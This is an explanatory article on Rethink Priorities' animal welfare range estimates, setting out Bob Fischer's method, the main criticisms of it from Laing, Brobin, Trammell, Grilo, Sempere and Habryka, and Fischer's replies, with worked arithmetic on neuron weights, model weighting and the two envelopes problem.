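# Criticisms of Bob Fischer's animal welfare range estimates, and his replies

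## How the welfare ranges were produced and what they measure

Bob Fischer is a philosopher at Texas State University and a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders. From May 2021 to February 2023 he led its Moral Weight Project, which tried to estimate how well and how badly life can go for farmed animals compared with humans. Fischer first published the results, which covered eleven species, in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, the EA Forum. He then edited a book-length version, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024). People who compare charities for animals with charities for people now widely use the figures, often as moral weights.

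Fischer (2024) writes in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted* that effective altruists want to do as much good as possible with their charitable money. A charity that hands out malaria nets can count its results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy human life lost, but a campaign to get hens out of cages has no such unit. Fischer told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that before the welfare range estimates, some funders split their money between causes without comparing them, while others compared them using neuron counts or a gut feeling.

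### What a welfare range is

A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at one time. The project expresses an animal's range as a fraction of a human's, so a range of 0.5 means, roughly, that the animal's best and worst moments are half as intense as a human's.

Fischer and his co-authors take "can" in that definition to mean what is realistically possible given a species' biology, which rules out fanciful cases. In practice they set the top of the human range lower still, at the average welfare of an average person in full health, because nobody knows how to compare a drug-induced high with a chicken's enjoyment of corn.

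Welfare ranges don't account for lifespan. If an animal has a range of 0.5 and lives 10 years, while a human lives 80, its capacity for welfare over a whole life is one sixteenth of a human's. Fischer therefore rejects the reading that a range of a third for chickens makes one person worth three chickens. Most charity decisions don't require the whole-life figure, since they compare a year of relief for some animals with a year of healthy life for some people.

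Two philosophical assumptions connect the welfare range to decisions. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the one living it. If it is true, the range depends only on the intensity of valenced experiences, the ones that feel good or bad. Variety doesn't itself widen the range, even though a human life may contain far more kinds of sorrow than a chicken's. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A moral weight is the adjustment that makes a benefit to an animal comparable with a benefit to a human. The welfare range can serve as a moral weight given both assumptions and a few more about how to add up welfare.

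Many people reject hedonism, but Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that the choice of theory would probably change the differences between human and animal welfare ranges by less than a factor of ten, since pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on almost any view. In the 2023 post, Fischer gives a smaller figure, suggesting that a non-hedonist might cut the animal numbers by about two thirds.

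The post gives an example with invented numbers, in which a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, or 10% of the human range. A hen in a conventional cage is halfway to her worst possible state, at −2.5. Moving her to a cage-free barn, where she is a quarter of the way, at −1.25, gains her 1.25 units. One DALY is the positive half of the human range for a year, or 50 units, so each hen moved is worth 1.25 / 50 = 0.025 DALYs a year.

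This sum uses an assumption that the range itself does not need, namely that welfare stretches as far below the neutral point as above it. If the chicken's scale ran from −9 to 1, its range would still be 10% of a human's, but a quarter of the negative part would be 2.25 units and the same reform would avert 0.045 DALYs. (Fischer's own illustration of asymmetry also changes the human scale, to run from 0 to 100, and arrives at 0.225 DALYs. That looks like a slip: 2.25 divided by 100 is 0.0225.)

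### From theories of pleasure and pain to a list of traits

Nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pain directly, so the team began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. On one theory, they represent information that bears on survival, in a form that motivates the animal. On another, they serve as a common currency that lets an animal weigh food against danger. On a third, they help an animal learn to avoid what hurt it before.

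Each theory suggests traits that might go along with more intense experience, which the team called proxies. For example, if pain represents information, an animal that can represent more kinds of information might have a wider welfare range. The team therefore included the ability to handle numbers, though it looks irrelevant to welfare. They also included more obvious signs, such as whether an injured animal takes painkillers when it can get them. Other proxies concern parental care, anxiety-like behaviour, and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a rewarded habit when the reward moves elsewhere. The unsigned *Moral Weight Explainer* describes the link between any one proxy and intensity as typically a weak positive correlation.

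A team of philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists, fish welfare researchers, an animal welfare scientist and a veterinarian then searched the literature for each trait in each species. They recorded their judgments in *The Welfare Range Table*, which covers over 90 traits, as "likely no", "lean no", "lean yes", "likely yes" or "unknown". Many entries were "unknown", especially for species more distantly related to land vertebrates. The team rarely found evidence that an animal lacked a trait, because researchers seldom publish such findings.

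The researchers also scored each trait as present or absent, even where a human plainly has more of it than a bee. Fischer argues that there is no usable scale in the literature for most of the traits, and that adjustments the researchers devised themselves would introduce their own biases. Critics dispute this choice, the list of traits, and the weights given to the models.

### Models, simulation and two adjustments

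The team had no agreed formula for converting the list of proxies an animal has into a fraction of the human welfare range, so it built about a dozen models and kept eight. The simplest counts the animal's proxies and divides by the number a human has, assuming humans have them all. A variant leaves out social traits. Two cubic models raise the totals to the third power, which widens the gaps, so an animal with half the human total scores 0.125 instead of 0.5. Others use only the proxies in which the team had most confidence, or focus on pleasure and pain.

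Two of the eight models treat cognitive sophistication in opposite ways. The "higher/lower pleasures" model follows John Stuart Mill's idea that a more sophisticated mind can have better pleasures, so it favours humans. Under the "undiluted experience" model, animals with less cognition feel things more strongly because they cannot explain their feelings away. For example, a dog that sees its owner take out a suitcase cannot calm itself with the knowledge that the owner will be back on Sunday.

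Fischer dropped several other models. A "quantitative" model was missing too much data, and two others relied on assumptions beyond the project's own. He also left out the equality model, which gives every species the same range as humans, because critics could have accused the team of biasing the results in favour of animals.

The calculation was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and collects the results. In the technical account, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities explains that a "likely yes" meant a probability between 0.75 and 1 that the animal has the trait, a "lean yes" between 0.5 and 0.75, and so on down. An "unknown" counted as zero. In each of 10,000 runs, the program picked a probability from the interval, used it to decide at random whether the trait was present, and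 added up the results. Proxies in which the team had high confidence counted five times as much as the rest.

The first adjustment was for speed of experience. Some animals can see a light flicker at rates where humans see a steady glow, and they may fit more moments of experience into a second. The team put a 70% chance on morally relevant differences in the speed of experience and a 40% chance on flicker rates roughly tracking them, and multiplying these gives 28%. Taken as an expected value, the multiplier for an animal with twice the human flicker rate is 0.72 + 0.28 × 2, or 1.28. This is one way an animal's range can exceed a human's.

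The second adjustment multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning that it can have valenced experiences at all, to give a sentience-adjusted range. Duffy began with probabilities that three researchers had published in 2019 and moved them up or down according to how many signs of sentience an animal shows compared with unconscious processes in humans. She calls the exponent that controls the size of this update somewhat arbitrary. The median probability was 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens, 0.42 for bees, 0.33 for salmon and 0.04 for silkworms. The 2019 work did not cover salmon, so they got the crabs' prior, which partly explains why their probability is lower than that of bees. Shrimp also got the crabs' prior, but with no update.

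Finally, Duffy mixed the eight models with a ninth, the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's, giving each a weight of one-ninth.

### The 2023 estimates

The percentiles below are Fischer's published figures, given as fractions of a human's welfare range after both adjustments. The means come from Duffy's document, whose percentiles differ slightly from the published ones.

| Species | 5th percentile | 50th percentile (median) | 95th percentile | Mean |
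|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.484 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.136 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.190 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.044 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.018 |

The spread for pigs is very wide, and most of its lower half comes from the neuron model. A pig has about 0.5% as many neurons as a human, so this model gives a figure of about 0.005. It supplies one draw in nine, which is more than 5% of all draws, so the 5th percentile is also about 0.005. Without the neuron model, the 5th percentile rises to about 0.2, while the median hardly changes. The top of the spread comes largely from the undiluted experience model.

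For bees, the mean is 15% of a human's range, about twice the median of 7%. Many of the bee draws are close to zero, either because they come from the neuron model, where a bee scores about a millionth, or because they combine a modest range with a low chance of sentience. A minority combine a model that gives bees a large range with a high chance of sentience and reach 40% or more, which raises the mean but not the median. For shrimp, the mean is about six times the median. Pigs are almost certainly sentient on Duffy's numbers, so their draws have less of a tail and the mean and median are close.

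The project published medians as its headline numbers, and the *Moral Weight Explainer* explains that extreme runs affect them less than they affect means. But a donor who wants the expected benefit of a shrimp campaign should multiply by the mean, which gives a result six times as large as the median does.

Duffy notes that all of these spreads reflect uncertainty within the method but not doubt about whether the method is a good one.

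Fischer calls the numbers "placeholders" and told 80,000 Hours that he did not want people to focus on them much. He defends looser claims, which assume hedonism and that the animals are sentient. He gives a probability of 0.7 that none of the farmed vertebrates has a welfare range more than double any other's, 0.65 that the ranges of humans and those vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another, and 0.6 that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of the vertebrates'.

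These claims assume that the animals are sentient, whereas the table's figures are adjusted for the probability that they are. Salmon are at 0.056 in the table, and dividing by their one-in-three chance of sentience gives about 0.17, which is within a factor of ten of the human range. The claims are also much weaker than the table's estimates. A shrimp could have a thousandth of a human's range and still satisfy the last two claims, and Fischer leaves a 35% chance that the gap between humans and farmed vertebrates is wider than tenfold.

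### What changed in the book

Fischer says the book uses the same basic method as before, but the set of models has changed. The critical essay *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* lists three models, compared with nine in the 2023 estimates. The first is a simple additive model that counts 48 behavioural proxies. The second is a neurophysiological model that combines the number of neurons, the number in the brain structures that integrate sensory information, and how densely they are packed. The third is the equality model, which Fischer had left out in 2023. The book gives 60% of the weight to the additive model, 30% to the neurophysiological model and 10% to the equality model.

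Most of the confusion over the number of proxies comes from counts of different things. The figure of 48 is the number of behavioural traits in the book's additive model, while "over 90" refers to the traits in the original literature review. Fischer's "over 100" in the 2023 post covers both qualitative and quantitative proxies, so it probably includes the measurements collected for the quantitative model he then dropped.

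Bringing back the equality model has a large effect on the estimates for small animals. With 10% of the weight on a range equal to a human's, the average for any sentient animal cannot fall below 0.1, whatever the other two models imply. That 0.1 can be most of the estimate for a black soldier fly, though it hardly matters for a pig.

The book's welfare range for shrimp is usually reported as 8.0% of a human's, up from a median of 3.1% in 2023. One reader's list of the book's means on the EA Forum gives 27% for shrimp, the same as for octopuses, so that figure may be a copying error. The list also gives 44% for pigs, 40% for chickens, 24% for carp and 7.3% for black soldier flies. The figure for flies is more than five times the 2023 median but about 1.7 times the 2023 mean, and the figure for carp is nearly three times the median but about 1.4 times the mean. The 8.0% figure for shrimp is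 well above the 2023 median but well below the 2023 mean of 19%, so whether the estimate rose or fell depends on which one it is compared with.

*Weighing Animal Welfare* has no estimate for larvae, so it doesn't replace the old silkworm figure. The book's page describes its results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". Fischer has since said that Rethink Priorities now stands behind only what the book contains.

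## Objections to the proxy list, the scoring and the weighting of models

### Scoring traits as present or absent

When the researchers found anxiety-like behaviour in pigs, they gave pigs the same score for it as humans. Nick Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, objects to this in *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024). He thinks a human's anxiety is probably more intense than a pig's, and guesses that a proper discount would lower the estimates by a factor of two to ten. James Brobin makes a similar complaint in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (June 2026). He points out that shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos probably have far more complex social lives.

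Fischer had accepted the limitation in Rethink Priorities' 2023 post. He thinks researchers could grade reversal learning, since they can measure how quickly an animal drops the old habit. If it turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, he writes, the results could change significantly. Parental care is harder to grade, and he expects any attempt to introduce a bias towards humans.

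But giving a hen the full score for parental care may be biased too. If humans have more of most of these traits, and more of a trait means more intense feeling, then the error nearly always favours the animal. The error could also be large. An animal with half of the human traits, each to half the human degree, scores 0.5 on a simple count but would score 0.25 if degree were counted. If it had each trait to a tenth of the human degree, it would score 0.05. However, more of a trait may not mean more intense feeling. A bonobo's complicated social life might give it more kinds of distress than a shrimp has without making the worst of them any worse, and under hedonism only the intensity counts.

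Missing data has the opposite effect, because a trait that nobody has studied counts as absent. Fischer suspects this is the main reason carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens. In his reply to Brobin, he agreed with all the limitations and added that these two errors bias the estimates in different directions. He said it was an open question where the estimates would end up after the corrections, but "almost certainly not at the precise numbers we gave".

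He is right about the directions of the errors, but their sizes may be very different. Dividing the pig's median by its probability of sentience gives about 0.53. If researchers found every missing trait in pigs, a simple count would rise to 1, which is less than double. For salmon, the same calculation allows roughly a sixfold rise. A discount for degree has no such limit, so the two errors might cancel for a fish, but there is less reason to expect that for a pig.

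Critics also pointed out that the literature review found few negative results, though animals surely lack many of the traits. Fischer called this a good objection. He accepted that a discount of 25% to 50% might make sense, which would put chickens between about 0.17 and 0.25, but he thought a 90% discount unreasonable because animals will turn out to have some of the unknown traits. He may have conceded too much. An unknown trait already scores zero, so learning that hens lack it would not lower their score. The discount makes sense only for traits that the team marked "yes" based on a literature that favours positive results.

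Fischer also told Laing about choices that had worked against the animals. One was to take humans as the index species and assume that they have every trait, which he said "precludes the possibility of any other animal having welfare ranges larger than humans". The published figures contradict this, since the 95th percentiles for octopuses (1.471), shrimp (1.149) and pigs (1.031) exceed the human value because of the speed adjustment and the undiluted experience model. The choice does stop animals from scoring higher than humans on a plain count of traits, because they get no credit for senses that humans lack, such as the ability to detect magnetic fields. Laing doubts that any of the choices Fischer listed would change the results by more than a factor of two.

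### The length of the list

Brobin expects that if the list had 5,000 traits instead of 48, animals with more sophisticated minds would score higher relative to other animals, since they probably have many more narrow abilities. He also doubts that some of the traits belong on the list. For example, if anxiety crowds out other emotions, an anxious animal's worst moment may be no worse than a calm animal's.

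Fischer shares some of the doubts about particular traits. He replies that at least one theory of pleasure and pain supports each trait, and that nobody has an independent measure of welfare ranges to check the list against, so it is safer to include too many traits than too few.

This answers the complaint about anxiety better than the complaint about length. Being inclusive doesn't determine how finely to divide the traits. Sociality could be one entry, on which a hen and a human tie, or twenty entries, from recognising companions to keeping promises, of which the hen might have five. Splitting the entry this way would lower the hen's score for sociality from 1 to 0.25 without any new discovery about hens.

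Brobin adds that one could just as easily apply a logarithm or an exponential to the total. If some traits multiply one another's effects, each additional trait should count for more than the last. The two cubic models of 2023 worked this way, but the book's additive model does not.

Fischer's broader reply to Brobin was that these are "toy models" which no one should trust on their own. He said they make sense only alongside general arguments that hedonism implies small differences between species, and with a policy of not assuming differences that one can't justify. A reader who rejects those arguments therefore has little reason to be persuaded by the trait counts.

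### Size and acuity

Philip Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, argues that two experiences can be equally intense and still differ in size, so even a perfect list of an animal's feelings and their intensities might leave out how large its experience is. If both of someone's arms ache and one stops, the remaining ache is as intense as before, but the person feels better because there is less pain overall. Similarly, someone who gains sight in a blind eye gets a wider field of vision, and the things they could already see don't shrink. Trammell suggests that a fly's field of experience might be tiny. The fly could then feel depressed "from head to toe", as intensely as a human does, but have much less welfare at stake.

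Trammell and Fischer discussed the idea and found that they disagreed about split brains. Both accept that cutting the nerves connecting the two halves of a brain creates two streams of experience, each of which feels one side of the body. Fischer holds that each stream has nearly all the capacities of the original person, say 0.99 of the welfare range, so an ice bath is 1.98 times as bad as it was before the operation. Trammell thinks that each stream is about half the size of the original, so the bath is still only about 0.99 times as bad as before.

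Fischer's answer leads to an odd result if the brain is divided further. If cutting a brain in two nearly doubles the welfare at stake, rebuilding it as the brains of several small animals should increase the total again. Yet at some point the pieces would be only a collection of neurons with no welfare at all. Trammell finds it more natural to suppose that welfare grows faster than brain size. He admits that people who care less about insects than about birds may be biased towards minds like their own.

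Michael St. Jules, who used to work at Rethink Priorities, replied that the location of a pain and its unpleasantness are separate. The sense of where it hurts is spread out like a visual field, but the unpleasantness may not be. There is some evidence that the same brain structures produce the unpleasantness of a burn, of social rejection and of seeing someone else in pain, and the last two may have no location in the body. If so, a larger body map doesn't mean more suffering. Trammell answered that a burnt hand plainly hurts in the hand, and that feeling the pain there is useful to the animal. St. Jules thought attention could serve the same purpose by directing the mind to the injured part.

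Another reader asked whether the theory implies that deaf people matter less. Trammell replied that the brain often rewires itself to make more of the remaining senses, so a deaf person's experience may be just as large or larger. This is reasonable, but it also shows how hard it would be to measure the size of a shrimp's experience.

The objection exposes a gap in the method, since a list of capacities would look almost the same for half a brain as for a whole one. How much this matters depends on how size varies with the brain. If size were proportional to the number of neurons, the pig's estimate of 0.515 would shrink by a factor of 200, to about 0.0026. Someone who gave that possibility a 50% chance, and otherwise accepted the original estimate, would arrive at an estimate of about 0.26.

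Another objection is that many of the proxies are about learning and decision-making, which bear most directly on an animal's acuity, or how many levels of pain it can tell apart. They are weaker evidence of how bad its worst pain is. A contributor to the EA Forum called this the acuity problem in August 2026 and gave the example of an imaginary man who can feel slight discomfort and unbearable agony but nothing in between. His acuity is very low, but his range is as wide as anyone's.

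Evolution could improve an animal's choices either by adding levels of pain within its existing range or by widening the range. An ant that felt only two levels of pain, with mild hunger and the fear of drowning both at the lower one, might risk drowning to reach a leaf. Adding a level between the two or above them would solve the problem, but only a level above them would widen the range.

Animals with fewer levels of pain might also have a less intense worst pain. Needlessly severe pain might distract a simple animal from other dangers, or require more demanding biology. But a starving animal may do well to ignore everything else, and nobody knows whether intense feelings use more energy than mild ones. Unlike Trammell's objection, the objection that the number of levels may not track intensity doesn't favour humans, because an insect with very few levels of pain might still have a terrible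 top level. It is a reason to widen the error bars in both directions.

### Neuron counts

Laing would have given more weight to neuron counts, which are concrete and correlate fairly well with intelligence and with people's intuitions. A human has about 200 times as many neurons as a pig, but the median welfare range estimate for pigs is about half the human range. Neuron counts had a weight of about 11% in 2023, though Laing suspected it was less than 5%. The book's neurophysiological model has a weight of 30%.

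In Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, Adam Shriver argues against relying on neuron counts. A human has 86 billion neurons and a chicken has 220 million, so a simple neuron count would make the human's welfare 390 times as important. Shriver argues that the count is a poor guide even to how much information a brain can process. That also depends on the number of connections, the distance between neurons, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again, and some of these factors favour small brains. Bees have few neurons, but they play, and they can use one sense to recognise an object they know through another.

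The link to suffering is even weaker. Some human studies associate greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in one region, while others associate more pain with less brain volume. Neuroscientists have run hundreds of imaging experiments on pain without finding a way to infer its intensity from the amount of brain activity. Nobody thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse than an adult on an intelligence test.

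Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one contributor among many. That seems right, though his main objection to them, that nobody has shown they are reliably connected with intensity, also applies to the behavioural traits.

Fischer told Laing that one could raise the weight on neurons considerably without much effect. The arithmetic for pigs supports him, as long as the models are averaged. Take 0.515 as the estimate from everything else and 0.005 as the estimate from neurons, and let *w* be the weight on neurons. To cut the result tenfold, to 0.0515, requires

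0.005*w* + 0.515(1 − *w*) = 0.0515,

which gives *w* = 0.91. Even a model that put pigs at zero would need 90% of the weight to cut the average tenfold. Laing's own guess was that this choice changed the results by a factor of between 1.5 and 5, and for pigs that corresponds to a weight of between about 34% and 81%.

The project's headline figures, however, are medians, which respond differently to the weight given to the neuron model. Without that model, about 95% of the draws for pigs lie above 0.2. As its weight approaches one half, the median falls towards the bottom of those draws, and once the weight passes one half, the median drops to about 0.005. So Fischer's reply works for modest changes in the weight, but someone who thought neuron counts slightly more likely than not to be the right measure would get a median a hundred times lower.

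Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on these estimates, reported in a comment on Brobin's essay that raising each animal's neuron count to the power of 0.188 fits the book's sentience-adjusted ranges fairly well. On that curve, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons gets about 7% of a human's range. Grilo considers any power from 0 to 2 reasonable, and a power of 1 would give the same animal a millionth of a human's range. Brobin suggested that the curve fits because the additive model counts cognitive abilities, and animals may need more neurons to have more of them.

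### The weights on the models

Grilo mainly objects that the weights are close to arbitrary. In a comment on Laing's post, he noted that the book seems to have only one line about them. He argues that people who can't justify a weight tend to give every option at least a few per cent, which can be a huge mistake when the options differ enormously.

He illustrates this with gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, so the correct exponent is −2. Suppose 60% of a group of seven-year-olds choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. Averaging their answers gives −45.2, which is absurd, and we should instead conclude that the children don't know the exponent.

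The equality model, which has a 10% weight, shows how much the weighting can matter. If both other models gave a sentient animal a millionth of a human's welfare range, the book's average would still be 0.1000009. Cutting the weight on equality to 1% would lower the average to about 0.01, and cutting it to 0.1% would lower it to about 0.001. The estimate for such an animal is therefore almost equal to the weight on the equality model. The book gives shrimp a 40% chance of sentience, so equality alone contributes 0.04 after that adjustment, which is half of the reported 8.0% if that figure is a mean.

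Grilo's analogy is unfair in one respect, because physicists have measurements that rule out an exponent of −200, but nobody has a measurement that rules out equality between humans and shrimp. Fischer's policy of not assuming differences without evidence gives him a reason to include the equality model, but not to give it a weight of 10% rather than 1% or 30%. That choice affects the estimates for small animals more than anything in the literature review does.

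The weights matter much less for pigs and chickens, since the additive model already gives them a substantial fraction of the human range. Fischer defends this part of the results most firmly. In *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of *Weighing Animal Welfare*, he stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren’t that much less intense" than a human's.

Comparing two animals also requires deciding what the models' weights mean. A reader of Rethink Priorities' 2023 post asked whether one model is supposed to be true for every species. If so, the welfare ranges of pigs and shrimp should rise and fall together. Sampling the two ranges separately will sometimes combine the pig's 0.005 from a neuron model with the shrimp's 1 from the equality model, giving the result that a shrimp matters 200 times as much as a pig, which neither model implies.

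### The two envelopes problem

Averaging models also raises the two envelopes problem, which is named after a puzzle. One of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold double or half of what you have, so swapping appears to gain you 25% on average. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

Something similar happens with animals. Suppose there are even odds that a shrimp counts as much as a human or only 0.0001 as much. Measured in human units, the shrimp is worth (1 + 0.0001) / 2, or about 0.5 of a human. Measured in shrimp units, the human is worth either 1 shrimp or 10,000, which averages to about 5,000, so the shrimp is worth about 0.0002 of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,500, even though the odds are the same.

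Grilo worked through a more realistic case for chickens. He gave one-twelfth of the weight to the human-to-chicken neuron ratio of 389 and the rest to Rethink Priorities' median estimate, which puts a human's welfare range at about three times a chicken's. He also tried the geometric mean, which multiplies the possibilities instead of adding them and gives the same answer in either unit.

| Case | Average in human units | Average in animal units, converted | Geometric mean |
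|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp, even odds of 1 and 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Chickens, Grilo's figures | 0.305 | 0.028 | 0.223 |

Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities defended the project's use of human units in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024). He argues that people know what their own pain feels like, and that a pricked finger hurts the same amount whichever theory about neurons is true. If you learn that chickens feel more than you thought, you should revise your view of chickens, not your view of your own pain. The human value is therefore fixed at 1 across all the models, while the value of a shrimp varies, so it is a mistake to use the shrimp as the unit. St. Jules's *Welfare and moral weights* also argues for human units, and notes that they raise the priority of animals.

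Shiller adds that the models disagree about facts. Brian Tomasik, who first raised the problem for animals, was worried about averaging across ethical theories, which may have no common unit, just as there is no exchange rate between euros and degrees Fahrenheit. The project assumes one ethical theory, hedonism, and is uncertain only about which traits are evidence of intense feeling. (Shiller concedes that the higher/lower pleasures model is a partial exception, but says that removing it would change little.)

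A commenter called titotal objected that an alien could reason in the same way. Suppose a human thinks there is a 50% chance that an alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. If neurons determine moral worth, the alien is worth 3.025 humans on average, so the human should save the alien. But if the alien is equally uncertain about humans, it should save the human. Titotal thinks this must be wrong, because their situations are symmetrical.

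Lukas Finnveden added a version with money. Someone who has forgotten what any experience is like has no reason to prefer helping humans or aliens, and might pay a penny to switch to humans. When their experiences return, they take human experience as the unit and pay two pennies to switch back to aliens, whatever those experiences turn out to be like, so they are certain to lose money.

Shiller granted that the alien case is "a bit weird", but replied that the human and the alien have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience from the inside. He also argued that Finnveden's story needs strange starting beliefs. Suppose you think human and alien experience are each worth either 5 or 10. If you then find out that yours is worth 10, the alien's cannot be worth 20, so you can't go on thinking that it is equally likely to be double or half of yours.

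Finnveden accepted this, but said he had never seen anyone try it. A proper calculation would start with a guess about how intense experience could be, and people who then found their own lives more intense than expected would have evidence that humans matter more relative to animals. He suspects that nobody does this because the question is really about values, which have no common unit.

Shiller's defence works if there is a fact about how much a shrimp feels compared with a human. It doesn't help those who think, as Tomasik and Carl Shulman do, that what counts as suffering is partly up to us. Using the geometric mean doesn't solve the problem either. Shiller points out that a ratio can change because one side goes up or the other goes down, and that the right average depends on which happened.

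The problem largely doesn't affect the published medians, because inverting a set of ratios also inverts its median. If the median estimate of a chicken's range is a third of a human's, then the median estimate of a human's range is three times a chicken's. The mean doesn't invert this way, and in human units it depends mostly on the models that give the animal the largest range relative to a human's.

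## Whether the figures for shrimp and insects are too high

Many readers reject the figures for small animals without going through the models, because they find it unbelievable that a bee could have 15% of a human's welfare range. Other critics don't mind surprising results, but think biologists know too little about these animals, especially shrimp, to support any figure.

### Sempere's Bayesian adjustment

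In *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), Nuño Sempere expressed the disbelief mathematically, using chickens as his example. He expected similar results for other animals. In his prior, meaning his beliefs before considering the research, he assigned a 40% chance to not caring about chicken suffering at all. He spread the other 60% mostly between 1/5,000 and 1/100 of his concern for a human, which made his average 0.00172.

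Sempere put a 50% chance on the research having gone wrong. He assumed that flawed research could have produced any figure between 0 and 1, while sound research would give one within a factor of ten of the truth. After he updated on the published figure of 0.332, his average estimate rose only to 0.00196, and his probability that the research was wrong rose to 99.5%.

Sempere's result depends almost entirely on his prior. If an estimate of 0.332 is within a factor of ten of the truth, the true value is at least 0.033, and his prior gives values that high a probability of only about 0.2%. Even if he had started out 99% sure that the research was sound, he would have ended up about 66% sure that it was wrong.

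Sempere presents the exercise as an illustration. He knowingly treated a welfare range as a measure of how much a chicken is worth, and when he called the estimate "wrong", he meant that it did not match his own values. He accepts that it may be right for someone who shares the project's assumptions.

Fischer replied that people should basically ignore their priors about welfare ranges, because these are probably about something else, have never been checked and are biased. Sempere's prior, for instance, was about how much he cares about chickens, whereas the estimate is about how intensely chickens can feel. Fischer added that someone could use the same method to justify giving very little weight to other humans. Sempere accepted this as a drawback of only describing one's own values, but doubted that people who believe in moral facts could convince a white supremacist either.

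Fischer is right about the mismatch, but Sempere could fix it by using a prior about intensity instead. If that prior were just as low, the result would be the same. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone has good grounds for a confident prior about how intensely a chicken or a shrimp can feel.

### The dispute over bees

The essay *Don't Eat Honey* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, used the bee estimate to argue that honey is worse than any other common animal product. A kilogram of honey takes over 200,000 days of bee farming, while a kilogram of chicken takes 23 days of chicken farming. If a day of a bee's life is as unpleasant as a day of boring lectures, and bees suffer 15% as intensely as people, then eating a kilogram of honey causes as much suffering as making someone sit through 30,000 days of those lectures.

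Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who thinks a bee's suffering is 15% as important as a human's does not seem to have thought about it reasonably. He said he had read Rethink Priorities' report and argued about it for many hours. He objected that it was built on hedonic utilitarianism and that its method, in his view, mostly ignores how brains work. He thought such an extreme conclusion should have made people recheck their reasoning. He argued that behaviour is weak evidence, since a video game character could pass many of the same tests.

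Another commenter in the *Don't Eat Honey* thread thought it unreasonable to be so sure that bees matter very little. The commenter argued that whatever makes suffering bad might be quite simple, and that a bee's brain might produce about as much of it as a human's. After allowing for views on which humans matter far more, the commenter guessed 1%. Habryka said 1% seemed crazy to him too, but not crazy enough on its own to make him look for a social explanation of why people believe it.

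The 15% figure is adjusted for the 42% probability that bees are sentient. Without that adjustment it is about 35%, so the project's implied figure for a sentient bee is even higher than the one Habryka attacked. But a much lower figure wouldn't necessarily justify eating honey. At 1%, the 30,000 days of lectures would fall to 2,000, which is still a lot for a kilogram. The argument is more vulnerable on its claim that bees have bad lives. A beekeeper in the thread said that wild colonies in trees lose 25% to 50% of their number, compared with about 30% for managed hives.

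In 2023, Fischer wrote that he too found it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon. But he worried about a bias towards vertebrates, thought that bees were "really impressive", and noted that the plausible ranges for the two animals overlap a great deal. He let the result stand because he knew of no way to adjust the scores that wasn't arbitrary.

Michael St. Jules suspected that salmon ranked below bees mainly because the team had borrowed the salmon's probability of sentience from crabs. Luke Muehlhauser had earlier estimated a 70% chance for rainbow trout, which belong to the salmon family, and only 20% for a species of crab. Using 70% for salmon would raise their median from 0.056 to about 0.12, well above the 0.071 for bees. St. Jules also thought that the team might have underestimated the number of neurons in salmon by a factor of about 100. Fischer explained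 that the team had taken the count from zebrafish, which are much smaller, and meant it as the lowest reasonable figure.

Disbelief helped St. Jules find an input that the team had borrowed from the wrong kind of animal. But correcting it would raise the salmon figure and leave the bee figure unchanged. Fischer also pointed out that if the team had focused on signs of strong feeling, as St. Jules preferred, the gap between humans and invertebrates would probably have been even smaller. Much of the existing gap comes from counting so many cognitive abilities.

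### Fischer's case for not balking

In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer argues that if the project had found that chickens and humans have roughly equal welfare ranges, that result alone wouldn't be a reason to suspect a mistake.

Some people would object to the practical consequences. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, so if chickens could feel as intensely as humans, utilitarians should probably move a lot of money from people to animals. Fischer thinks that anyone who finds this unacceptable should blame utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare impartially and adds it up. There are so many animals that the consequences would probably be radical even if their welfare ranges were much smaller. He also thinks it perverse to reject a factual claim because its moral consequences are unwelcome. For example, nobody should deny that people are dying of preventable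 diseases just because admitting it might oblige them to help.

A critic could answer that utilitarianism has better support than the claim about chickens, so that claim is the one to reject. Fischer replies that this is circular, because utilitarianism is supported partly by its fit with common moral judgments, and it may fit them only if animals have small welfare ranges.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts utilitarianism and doubts only the figures for chickens. It is less effective against Habryka, who doubts both. Someone who finds a conclusion incredible should become less confident in all the assumptions that together lead to it, especially those with the least support. Fischer shows that utilitarianism is partly responsible for the conclusion, but the conclusion is still a reason to doubt the welfare ranges.

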